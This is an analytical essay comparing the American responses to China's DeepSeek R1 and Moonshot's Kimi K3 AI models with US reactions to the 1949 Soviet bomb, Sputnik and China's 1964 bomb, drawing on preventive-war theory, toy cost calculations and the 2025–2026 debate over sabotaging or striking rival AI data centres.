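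BIS gave military reasons for the November rule, citing the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, to coordinate cyber-espionage and to disrupt computer systems. In June, before K3, the Pentagon had accused Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD of supporting the Chinese armed forces. But the harshest threats that followed K3 were economic. Bessent threatened China with sanctions, and BIS warned countries that tolerated evasion of its rule that they could face import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. Official statements and press reports about K3 described no threat of force against Moonshot, its data centres or the Chinese state, even though the United States was at war with Iran at the time and so was not unwilling to use force in general.

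## How the United States reacted to rival surprises in 1949, 1957 and 1964

Nobody has reported an American threat of force over R1 or Kimi K3. Whether that is unusual depends on how Washington reacted when earlier rivals advanced sooner than Americans expected, or by a route they had not foreseen. Three Cold War surprises are good cases for comparison: the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 and the Chinese atomic test of October 1964. In 1949 and 1964, some American officials wanted to attack the rival or at least studied how to do it. Historians can now compare many of the officials' secret papers with what the government said at the time.

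### The Soviet bomb

In July 1948 the CIA thought it remotely possible that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but considered mid-1953 the most probable date. Soviet scientists exploded one on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. These dates fit History News Network's estimate that the analysts were off by one to four years, but not Langan Riekhof and Lin's estimate of five years or more.

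When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Moscow announced nothing. The first evidence was radioactive dust that an American aircraft collected over the North Pacific, which set off the 112th alert of the American detection system. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Officials therefore had good reason to doubt the alert. They sent up more aircraft, had two laboratories analyse the samples and secretly consulted the British. On 9 September the CIA's director could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination", as Foreign Policy recounts. Two weeks later Truman announced the test. In his statement, *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949), he said that Americans were entitled to know of developments in atomic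 energy as far as national security allowed. He also wanted to speak before Moscow could boast of the test. Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could detect one.

Truman's scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended in October 1949 against a rush to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. He also ordered a review of American strategy. Officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed it in April as a secret paper, NSC-68, in which they called for a large military build-up. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. The defence budget for the following year then grew from about $13.5 billion to about $48 billion, mostly because of the war rather than the Soviet test that had prompted the plan.

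Preventive war had supporters inside the government before and after the test. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it clashed with the American ideal of never striking first. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found it common among officials until 1954. Nitze's group considered it in NSC-68 and rejected it, partly because Americans would find it unacceptable and partly because an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff had reason to agree on the second point. The historian Holloway notes that a committee they set up had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

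The argument for preventive war became public in August 1950, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The government disowned his speech the next day. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war. He refused to use force when the United States had roughly 170 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had just exploded its only one.

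### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, an 84-kilogram metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced that they would launch a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, but most Americans had assumed that theirs would go first. Nobody could doubt the launch, since amateurs around the world picked up the signal on their radios.

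The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the intercontinental missile that Moscow said it had tested in August. The satellite itself was harmless, but a country that could put one into orbit could probably land a nuclear warhead on an American city. The United States did not yet have a working missile with that range.

The American response was mostly organisational and scientific. In February 1958 the Eisenhower administration set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA, to fund ambitious military technology. In July Congress passed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency. A month later it passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for loans and fellowships in science, mathematics and languages. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, had reached orbit on 31 January, less than four months after Sputnik.

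President Eisenhower resisted calls for a much larger response to Sputnik. He told reporters that the satellite did not raise his fears "one iota". One of his officials pointed out that the Soviet Union, by flying over other countries without asking, had made it harder to object when American spy satellites did the same. In November a panel of outside experts under Rowan Gaither, which Eisenhower had appointed before Sputnik, urged him to spend about $44 billion over five years on missiles, defences and fallout shelters. Nitze had helped write the panel's report too. Eisenhower agreed to speed up some missile work and protect his bombers better, but he rejected the shelter programme.

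Newspapers obtained the panel's conclusions, and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed no sign of such a buildup, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was ahead.

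Eisenhower's administration had formally rejected preventive war in 1954, and there is no sign that he reopened the question over Sputnik. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and bombers that could reach the United States, so even a successful attack on its launch site would have risked nuclear war.

### The Chinese bomb

The third case took longer to unfold, because American intelligence had expected a Chinese test since 1960. The CIA thought 1963 the most likely year, while Air Force analysts thought the test might come as early as late 1961. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, treats the Air Force estimate as typical of the service's exaggerated forecasts. Analysts were unsure when China would be ready and how it was making its explosive.

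An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, made in a nuclear reactor, or highly enriched uranium, made in a large industrial plant. The other nuclear powers had started with plutonium, so U.S. analysts assumed that China would too. They concluded from aerial photographs that a plant at Baotou contained a plutonium reactor and that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far from ready. In fact, Baotou made uranium compounds, and Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January 1964. The main source for this account is *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000).

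President Kennedy had been considering force against China's nuclear plants. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". An official who ran the arms control agency later remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the plants. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded talk of an "accidental drop" on the plants in his diary entry for 21 June 1963. The government cut that passage from its official published record, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

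Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April 1963 they replied with a list of options ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air raids and the use of a nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering letter, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might sign a treaty under attack and then break it, and an American attack could lead to a wider war. The Chiefs thought the danger would be much smaller if the Soviet Union took part or at least agreed.

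Kennedy therefore tried Moscow, which had fallen out with Beijing. In July his envoy Averell Harriman, who was there to negotiate the test ban, had instructions to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb, since those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. On 31 July, a few days after Harriman's report, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese programme with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs finished the plan in December, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

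In September 1963 Chiang Kai-shek's son visited Washington from Taiwan, which his father led, and proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which he thought had been based on hope. The two governments agreed to set up a group to study the idea.

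Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did most to turn opinion against an attack. In a long study finished in 1963, he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China with nuclear weapons and Chinese forces could not reach the United States, so Beijing would have to stay cautious. In April 1964 he examined four ways of attacking the programme:

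- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the plants completely.
- Taiwan's air force was too weak to do it, and Washington could not hide any help it gave.
- Agents inside China could not do it, because the United States had none available for the task.
- A team of about 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage after a parachute drop, but could not wreck a whole plant.

Johnson admitted that a successful attack would remove a reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build bombs. But the United States might not know of every plant, and China could rebuild in four or five years, probably underground. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought the threat too small to justify these risks unless China first committed major aggression.

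On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed to let China's first nuclear test happen rather than make an unprovoked attack to stop it, and Johnson approved. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), the CIA director's note of the meeting, records Secretary of State Dean Rusk saying that the exact date did not matter for policy because the test was inevitable. The advisers still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, which could have meant a warning to China or even an agreement on a preventive attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Ten days after the meeting, the Soviet ambassador told National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States.

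China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Within four days American scientists were surprised to find from the debris that it used uranium. President Johnson reassured his allies, played down the danger and afterwards relied on trade controls to keep advanced goods out of China's nuclear programme. Some officials still considered force. In November Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested bombing the nuclear plants if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. In 1965 the Navy proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage, but the United States carried out neither attack.

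Burr and Richelson attribute the restraint to the Soviet refusals, the president's fear of war with China, the coming election and Robert Johnson's arguments. The influence of Johnson's arguments is the hardest to judge. Rusk liked the studies and sent the president a summary, but nobody knows whether the president read it. Bundy read a version of the analysis and thought it understated the danger. The refusals probably mattered more, since even LeMay had said that an attack made little sense without Moscow. We also can't know what Kennedy would have done had he lived.

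Bundy claimed in 1988 that the discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents show that there was serious planning, since the Joint Chiefs wrote an attack plan and officials worked with Taiwan on a raid. They don't settle whether there was real intent, because armed forces plan for many things that no president means to order. A well-connected columnist wrote in 1963 that Kennedy's circle had agreed in principle to stop China by any means, but nobody published documentary proof that Kennedy's government had considered force until a historian did so in 1988.

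### R1 beside the three

| | Soviet bomb, 1949 | Sputnik, 1957 | Chinese bomb, 1964 | R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military meaning | A working atomic bomb | A rocket that could carry a warhead to America | A working atomic bomb, with no long-range missile or bomber to deliver it | General-purpose software with some military uses |
| Checking the evidence | 25 days from the test to the announcement | At once for the satellite, about four years for the number of missiles | Four days for the type of bomb, longer for its source | Days for the model, still unsettled for the chips and total spending |
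| Target to destroy | Atomic plants in a large and secretive country | A launch site in a nuclear-armed country | A few plants, one of which analysts had misidentified | None for R1, data centres for later models |
| American position | Far ahead | Behind in rockets, ahead in bombers | Far ahead | Ahead by months |
| Remedies short of force | Hydrogen bomb, rearmament | ARPA, NASA, education, missiles | Trade controls, reassurance, arms control | Chip controls, device bans, investment |

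The two bombs had an obvious military purpose, but someone had to find a military use for R1. Sputnik falls in between. In this respect, R1 gave officials much less reason to consider using force than any of the earlier surprises did.

The evidence about R1 most resembled the evidence about Sputnik. Outsiders could confirm the achievement almost immediately, but they had to guess at the capacity behind it, and many guessed too high. In 1957 they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and in 2025 some credited DeepSeek with 50,000 H100s. Eisenhower had photographs that let him discount the alarm, but American officials have not shown that they had equally good evidence about DeepSeek's chips.

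In 1964, analysts tracking China's bomb program watched for a reactor because other countries had used plutonium, and so misjudged a plant that was already making uranium for a bomb. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a similar failure of imagination for the surprise over R1. China watchers assumed that progress always depended on better hardware. They overlooked software tailored to a chip's exact strengths and weaknesses, an old technique that had gone out of fashion when computing power became cheap. Most AI researchers who read Chinese papers were not surprised, but officials seldom talked to them.

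In 1964, sabotage could have delayed China's next bomb because each bomb needed material from a large fixed plant. R1's weights and method were already public, so an attack on DeepSeek's servers could only have delayed the company's later models.

The United States also led in all of these fields except rockets, but by very different amounts. In 1964 China could not strike American territory with a nuclear weapon, and Robert Johnson could count on that advantage lasting for years. Epoch AI estimated the American lead over DeepSeek at six months.

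The remedies differ mostly in their timing. President Johnson made trade controls one of his main tools after the 1964 Chinese test. When R1 came out, the chip controls were already more than two years old, so Washington argued over whether they had failed as well as over what to do next.

### Which comparison fits best

Of the three surprises, Sputnik is the best match for R1 overall. In both cases, the public could see the achievement but not the resources behind it, politicians exaggerated the rival's hidden strength, and the government responded mainly with technology policy. Marc Andreessen's description of R1 as "AI's Sputnik moment" was a fair guide to the American reaction.

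The Sputnik comparison was a poorer guide to R1's achievement. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched first and the United States followed within four months. OpenAI released o1 first and DeepSeek followed in about the same time, so R1 resembles Explorer 1 more than Sputnik. The responses also differed in scale. Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had created ARPA, NASA and a federal programme of student aid. In the first year after R1, the White House wrote a plan containing many measures it already wanted, then agreed to allow the sale of a better chip to China.

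The 1964 case is more useful on the question of force. It also involved China, the United States was stronger, and for nearly two years American officials seriously considered attacking a small number of Chinese nuclear plants. They did most of this planning before the test, when they could still hope to prevent it. Most officials had paid little attention to DeepSeek before R1 came out, so they had no similar chance to consider stopping it.

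## Why the response was not military, and what that proves

American officials drew up plans to attack China's nuclear plants before 1964, but no evidence has emerged that they planned anything similar against Chinese AI laboratories after R1 or Kimi K3. The theory of preventive war suggests several reasons for the difference. Some would probably still hold for a much more alarming model, while others depended on the particular models DeepSeek and Moonshot released.

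### When preventive war pays

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) attributes states' failure to reach one partly to the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to behave moderately once it is strong, but nobody can hold it to the promise. So its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning, even if each side knows the other's strength exactly.

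In a simple version of Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year to whoever holds it. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ in any later year. Each year counts for δ times as much as the year before it, and a war costs the declining state c. The most that the rising state can offer to avoid war is the whole prize for this year. The declining state attacks anyway if

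δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total. If p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.4, war is worthwhile at any cost below 6, more than half the value of the prize. If p₂ is only 0.33, the left side is negative and war is not worthwhile even at zero cost. The rising state can offset a small shift by making concessions now, but a large and sudden shift leaves it with too little to offer.

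Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, applied this reasoning to new weapons. They found that a state that already has such a weapon is more likely to fight to keep a rival from getting it if the resulting shift in power would be large, likely and durable. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argued that sudden shifts in power usually happen because a government has decided to build a weapon. The government knows that a rival who sees the work may attack. If the work is easy to see, the threat of attack alone can prevent it, so there is no weapon and no war. War becomes possible when the rival cannot see the work well. The rival may then miss a real programme or attack an imaginary one, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

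These models describe governments, but a hedge fund's subsidiary built R1, and nothing suggests that its founder weighed the risk of an American attack before he published it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that commercial developers now lead much of the most advanced AI work and follow their own timetables. She worries that this weakens the signals governments send each other and lets a company's misstep cause a crisis that no government chose.

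### A toy calculation

Leaders who are considering a strike rarely know how strong the rival will become. In the simplest terms, a strike pays only if

q × s × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival's gain is both real and decisive, s is the chance that the strike works, L is the loss it would avert and C is its cost, including any retaliation. Let L be 100. If a strike has a 30 per cent chance of working and costs 20, q must be above 67 per cent. A rule that requires a licence for chip sales might have only a 10 per cent chance of working, but if it costs 0.2, it pays once q passes 2 per cent. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the true ones. They are useful for seeing which quantities matter most.

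A government that can do either should also compare the two. The table adds this comparison, along with some variations.

| Action | s | L | C | Pays if q is above | Beats the licence rule if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence rule | 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | 2% | |
| Air strike | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 67% | 99% |
| Air strike at twice the cost | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | Never | Never |
| Covert cyberattack | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 10% | 18% |
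| Air strike, ten times the loss | 0.3 | 1,000 | 20 | 7% | 10% |

If the danger is 67 per cent likely, the air strike only breaks even, while the licence rule is already worth about 6.5. Leaders would have to be almost certain of the danger before bombing became the better choice. A covert cyberattack becomes worthwhile at a much lower probability, because the victim may not retaliate or even know whom to blame. If governments ever abandon restraint over AI, they would probably start with covert cyberattacks, which outsiders would be least likely to notice.

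In the last row, the harm from the rival's success and the harm the licence rule would avert are both ten times as large. Some people expect losses on this scale from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. With L this large, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough to make bombing the better choice. People who disagree about preventive war over AI often disagree about L and q rather than the risks of bombing.

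### What may have held Washington back

At least seven possible reasons could explain why no state used force after R1 and K3. Because the outcome was the same both times, comparing the two releases cannot directly show which explanation is right. But each explanation has other implications that can be checked.

The simplest explanation is that neither model was likely to give China a decisive advantage, so q and L were both low. DeepSeek was still some months behind the leaders. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a gap of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. The same reasoning would apply if the Chinese company were a few months ahead.

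The political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks that neither government yet expects a decisive moment. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, he writes that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of official Chinese thinking, he adds, describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Officials' statements about the two releases fit this view. Trump thought cheaper AI might be good for American companies, and the White House's complaints in 2026 were about copied outputs and controlled chips, not an impending Chinese victory.

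The American lead in AI does not by itself explain the restraint, because in the theory a leader whose advantage is shrinking has the most reason to attack. The United States was far ahead of China when it considered bombing Chinese nuclear plants. A lead encourages restraint only if leaders expect it to last, and American leaders had some grounds to expect that. In written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about nine times as much per company. Chan wrote that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race for human-level AI mattered.

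Publishing R1's weights put s at zero for an attack on the model itself, but it does not explain why nobody threatened DeepSeek's later models, which would still need chips, buildings and engineers. K3 is a better test because the White House accused Moonshot of breaking the rules before the company had published K3's weights, when an attacker could in principle still have stopped them from spreading. Nobody reported any attempt. Attacking the hardware that the White House complained about would have meant bombing Thailand, an American ally.

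Officials had milder tools than a strike. They could block an app in a day and restrict a chip by sending a letter to Nvidia, and the toy calculation suggests that such options make a strike very hard to justify. Still, governments with mild options sometimes consider drastic ones, as Kennedy's did in 1963. How Washington used the milder tools is more informative. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, so he evidently thought that denying China the chip was not worth the cost. If that cost was as low as in the table, he must have put q below 2 per cent, far too low to justify a strike. But China's hold on rare earths had made chip controls much more costly. If the licence rule cost 5 instead of 0.2, a president could abandon it while thinking the danger almost as likely as not.

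Nuclear deterrence alone would probably have been enough to prevent an open attack on Chinese territory. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not change this, because a state could not realistically rehearse destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons at once. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons at random, cut their control systems off from outside networks and keep other means of delivery in reserve. But nuclear weapons did not stop Washington and Moscow from threatening each other over Berlin and Cuba. If deterrence were the main reason for the calm after R1, we might expect officials to have issued warnings or put forces on alert without attacking. They did neither, which suggests that they did not think the stakes were high enough. Deterrence also does much less to prevent sabotage that the victim cannot trace.

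Trade interests explain a good deal of the economic response, including the reversal over the H20 and the Entity List additions that BIS held back, but they explain less about the absence of force. The tariffs of April 2025 show that the Trump administration was willing to do serious damage to trade when it thought it had a good reason. Worry about magnet supplies would also be a reason not to bomb data centres, but it would matter only if officials wanted to bomb them.

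Uncertainty is the explanation for the lack of a military response that matters most to the dispute between the two theories. Trump hesitated in January 2025, when he said that nobody knew whether DeepSeek's claims were true. By July 2026 officials were more confident in their suspicions. They accused Moonshot six days after K3's release, before outsiders could examine the weights, which is closer to assuming the worst than anything they did after R1. But they used the accusation to justify economic measures. If doubt alone had prevented force in 2025, officials should have at least talked about force in 2026, when they were more confident.

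Kreps assumes that in a safer race, governments could see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress. R1 came close to meeting this condition, although DeepSeek's chips and spending stayed in doubt. It was therefore a much easier test of whether uncertainty leads to restraint than secret progress would be.

Of the seven explanations, the lack of a decisive advantage accounts for the most. Unlike nuclear deterrence and published weights, it both fits the two releases and explains why officials neither threatened China nor put forces on alert. It is also the explanation most likely to stop being true as AI improves.

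### The doctrine of sabotage and its critics

Strategists have mostly argued about preventive war in terms of future AI, with R1 and K3 in the background. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, set out the full case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the doctrine of deterrence by sabotage. Alexandr Wang was the executive who had claimed that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. The argument runs as follows:

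- A state that races to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers every other state.
- If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" that cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrents and leaves them at its mercy.
- Other states therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.
- AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, by means that range from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres.
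- Therefore a state that understands this will not try to dominate, just as nuclear powers do not start nuclear wars.

Hendrycks and colleagues say this describes the position the AI powers are already in. They want governments to keep it stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. They cite American planning against China's nuclear programme as a precedent for what frightened leaders may consider.

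The absence of sabotage after R1 is not evidence against MAIM. The doctrine concerns a state that is pulling ahead and trying to keep its advantage for itself, whereas DeepSeek was behind and released its model openly. The United States led in both January 2025 and July 2026, so on Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning, China had more reason to sabotage American projects than the United States had to sabotage Chinese ones. A test of the doctrine would have to examine how China reacts to closed American models.

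Mazarr thinks the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to start a war over, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. DeepSeek's case supports this second doubt. More than a year after R1's release, published estimates of how many chips the company had still differed severalfold, even though it was one of the most closely studied companies in the world.

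He also argues that a state might gamble on speed, because if it reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked, it could prevent the attack. He considers the comparison with nuclear weapons misleading. The Cold War stayed cold, he argues, because neither side could launch a successful first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being able and willing to strike first. He fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government watches the other's laboratories with growing paranoia.

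Mazarr's alternative depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so that no government faces a single moment when it must act or submit. If so, q and L stay fairly low at every step. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch it closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. The public record fits his forecast, since strong models have appeared every few months and rivals have usually caught up, but it includes only the models that companies release. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public, so outsiders have a limited view of what it can do. Mazarr concedes that leaders act on what they believe,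 and that a single dramatic threshold could change everything.

Other RAND researchers also want to remove the reasons for attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger to the belief that the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match humans across a wide range of tasks, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, so that it could survive another state's breakthrough. They say this is not a strategy for winning the race or slowing it down.

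These proposals change different terms in the toy calculation. A country that can withstand its rival's success lowers its own L. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three other ways to avert an attack on one's AI projects. Protecting and hiding facilities lowers the attacker's s, and a credible threat to retaliate raises C. Reassurance, through openness or shared technology, lowers q if it convinces the rival that no decisive gain is coming. Retaliation is the least useful of the three against sabotage, because the victim has to know whom to punish.

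Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, make a milder case than their title suggests. They think policymakers usually foresee the forces behind great shocks, such as the September 11 attacks, but fail to plan for their worst forms. They want Washington to prepare for hard choices and adapt its plans, while debating competing AI strategies with "humility and caution". Planning for the worst case is different from acting as if it were true. A government that has planned may be less likely to panic, but there is a danger that its rival will see only the planning.

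### The 2026 debate over striking Chinese data centres

That danger became visible within weeks of K3's release. On 27 August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). News coverage presented it as a proposal to bomb China. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, went further than Stokes had.

Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent, and works through four phases, from both countries pursuing it to both having it. In the phase where China is ahead, he discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar quotes him describing missile and bomb attacks as the final option, the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. But he recommends that the government hold an exercise to find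 out when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. He warns that AGI may arrive without a clear or observable moment. Either point makes a strike harder to justify, because the attacker would need to be confident that the danger is both real and close. Participants in an exercise who took these points seriously might well recommend against force.

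The Chinese reaction was angry. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that a founder of CNAS had later served in the White House, and suggested that extreme ideas could reach official policy in the same way. State newspapers have their own reasons to portray Washington as reckless, and there is no sign that the Trump administration adopted the idea. Less than a month after the event at which Stokes discussed his report, the two governments announced an AI dialogue. But the editorial is a small example of what Kreps fears, because an American study of a distant contingency looked to Beijing like preparation for an attack.

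In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain, retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history, in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of further targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

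Iran struck data centres to hurt the United States and its partners in a war already under way, not to keep an American company from building a better model, so the strikes were not a preventive war over AI. They do show that data centres are exposed to fairly cheap weapons and that at least one government regards them as legitimate targets in wartime. Both facts make it easier to imagine an attack in a future crisis between the United States and China. The exposure to cheap weapons also weakens the assumption that a strike would have to be large and elaborate, though damaging one building in Bahrain with a drone is far from stopping the AI industry of a country the size of China.

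### How little two cases can prove

The absence of force after R1 and K3 agrees with the view that uncertainty makes leaders wait. It also agrees, almost equally well, with the view that uncertainty makes them assume the worst. Suppose that on the worst-case view a surprise like R1 has a 2 per cent chance of leading to visible force, and that on the restraint view the chance is 0.1 per cent. The probability of seeing no force is then 98 per cent on the first view and 99.9 per cent on the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far an observation should move someone's belief between two hypotheses:

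0.98 / 0.999 ≈ 0.98

A ratio of 1 would mean that the observation was not evidence for either view. Someone who thought the two views equally likely before January 2025 should afterwards give the worst-case view a probability of 49.5 per cent. Counting K3 as well lowers that to 49.0 per cent if the two releases are treated as independent, which is generous because the same president dealt with both. It would take about 120 such cases to shift the odds tenfold towards restraint. A single use of force would shift them twentyfold the other way, because it is 20 times as likely on the worst-case view.

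The test would be stronger if worst-case thinking implied a higher chance of force than 2 per cent. If it implied a 50 per cent chance, the absence of force after R1 would halve the odds that states think this way. But people who worry about preventive war have not claimed anything so extreme. Even Kreps allows that states which fear the worst may get no further than standoffs and crises. Almost everyone expected the United States not to bomb DeepSeek, so the absence of an attack tells us little.

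The absence of milder signs is more informative, because they are more likely on the worst-case view. The chance of ultimatums, military alerts or declared red lines might be 15 per cent on that view and 2 per cent on the restraint view. If these were also absent, the likelihood ratio for one release would be 0.85 / 0.98, or about 0.87. Two releases together would lower the probability of the worst-case view from 50 to about 43 per cent. This is a modest change, and both the 15 and the 2 per cent are guesses.

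Covert action weakens the evidence further. If outsiders would discover only half of all uses of force, the 2 per cent falls to 1 per cent in the public record, and the ratio rises to 0.99. Such secrets can last a long time. Proof of Kennedy's deliberations over China's nuclear plants took 25 years to emerge. Outsiders identified Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, only in 2010, after it had been at work for some time, and reporters took about two more years to trace it to the American and Israeli governments.

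The most important weakness of R1 as a test is that it posed too little threat. According to Bas and Coe, an expected shift in power brings a risk of war when it is large, likely and durable. R1 was a modest step by a company that was still behind, and its published methods helped American developers too. Even leaders who habitually assume the worst would have found little in it to justify force, so the lack of a military response does not show whether Washington has such leaders.

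R1 and K3 show that Washington turned to accusations and export controls when a surprise fell below that level of danger. This somewhat supports the idea that officials treat commercially available AI as a trade and technology problem. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) likewise expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not destroy things physically. If she is right, leaders may keep reacting slowly even as the technology becomes more dangerous, because they see no physical destruction.

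### Evidence that would tell more

The best evidence would come from inside governments. The papers from the National Security Council's review of R1 would show whether officials asked only about data security and chips, or also asked which facilities mattered most to China's progress and how vulnerable they were. The committee papers of 1963 and 1964 show this for the Chinese bomb. The intelligence and armed services committees in Congress can request classified briefings on AI now, rather than wait 25 years for the papers to be declassified.

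Exercises can create conditions that have not yet occurred. RAND has run a series in which players act as the American government after a breakthrough in AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This fits the toy calculation, in which whether a strike looks worthwhile depends mostly on the estimate of L. However, an aggressive response is not necessarily a military one, and players face no real consequences for their choices. A more rigorous version would give similar groups the same breakthrough, vary only how decisive or how secret it seemed, and record who asked for force. The exercise that Stokes recommends could serve the same purpose if the government published some of the results.

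China's reactions to strong closed American models would be at least as informative as Washington's reaction to an open Chinese one, and more informative if strategists are right that the state falling behind is the one to watch. Useful signs would include cyberattacks meant to ruin training runs rather than steal from them, warnings from Beijing that some level of American progress is unacceptable, and Chinese planning documents that treat American data centres as targets even without a war over Taiwan. Changes in where and how each country builds data centres would also help, because a government that expected sabotage might scatter them, bury them or surround them with air defences. After Iran's strikes, though, it might do so for ordinary wartime reasons too.

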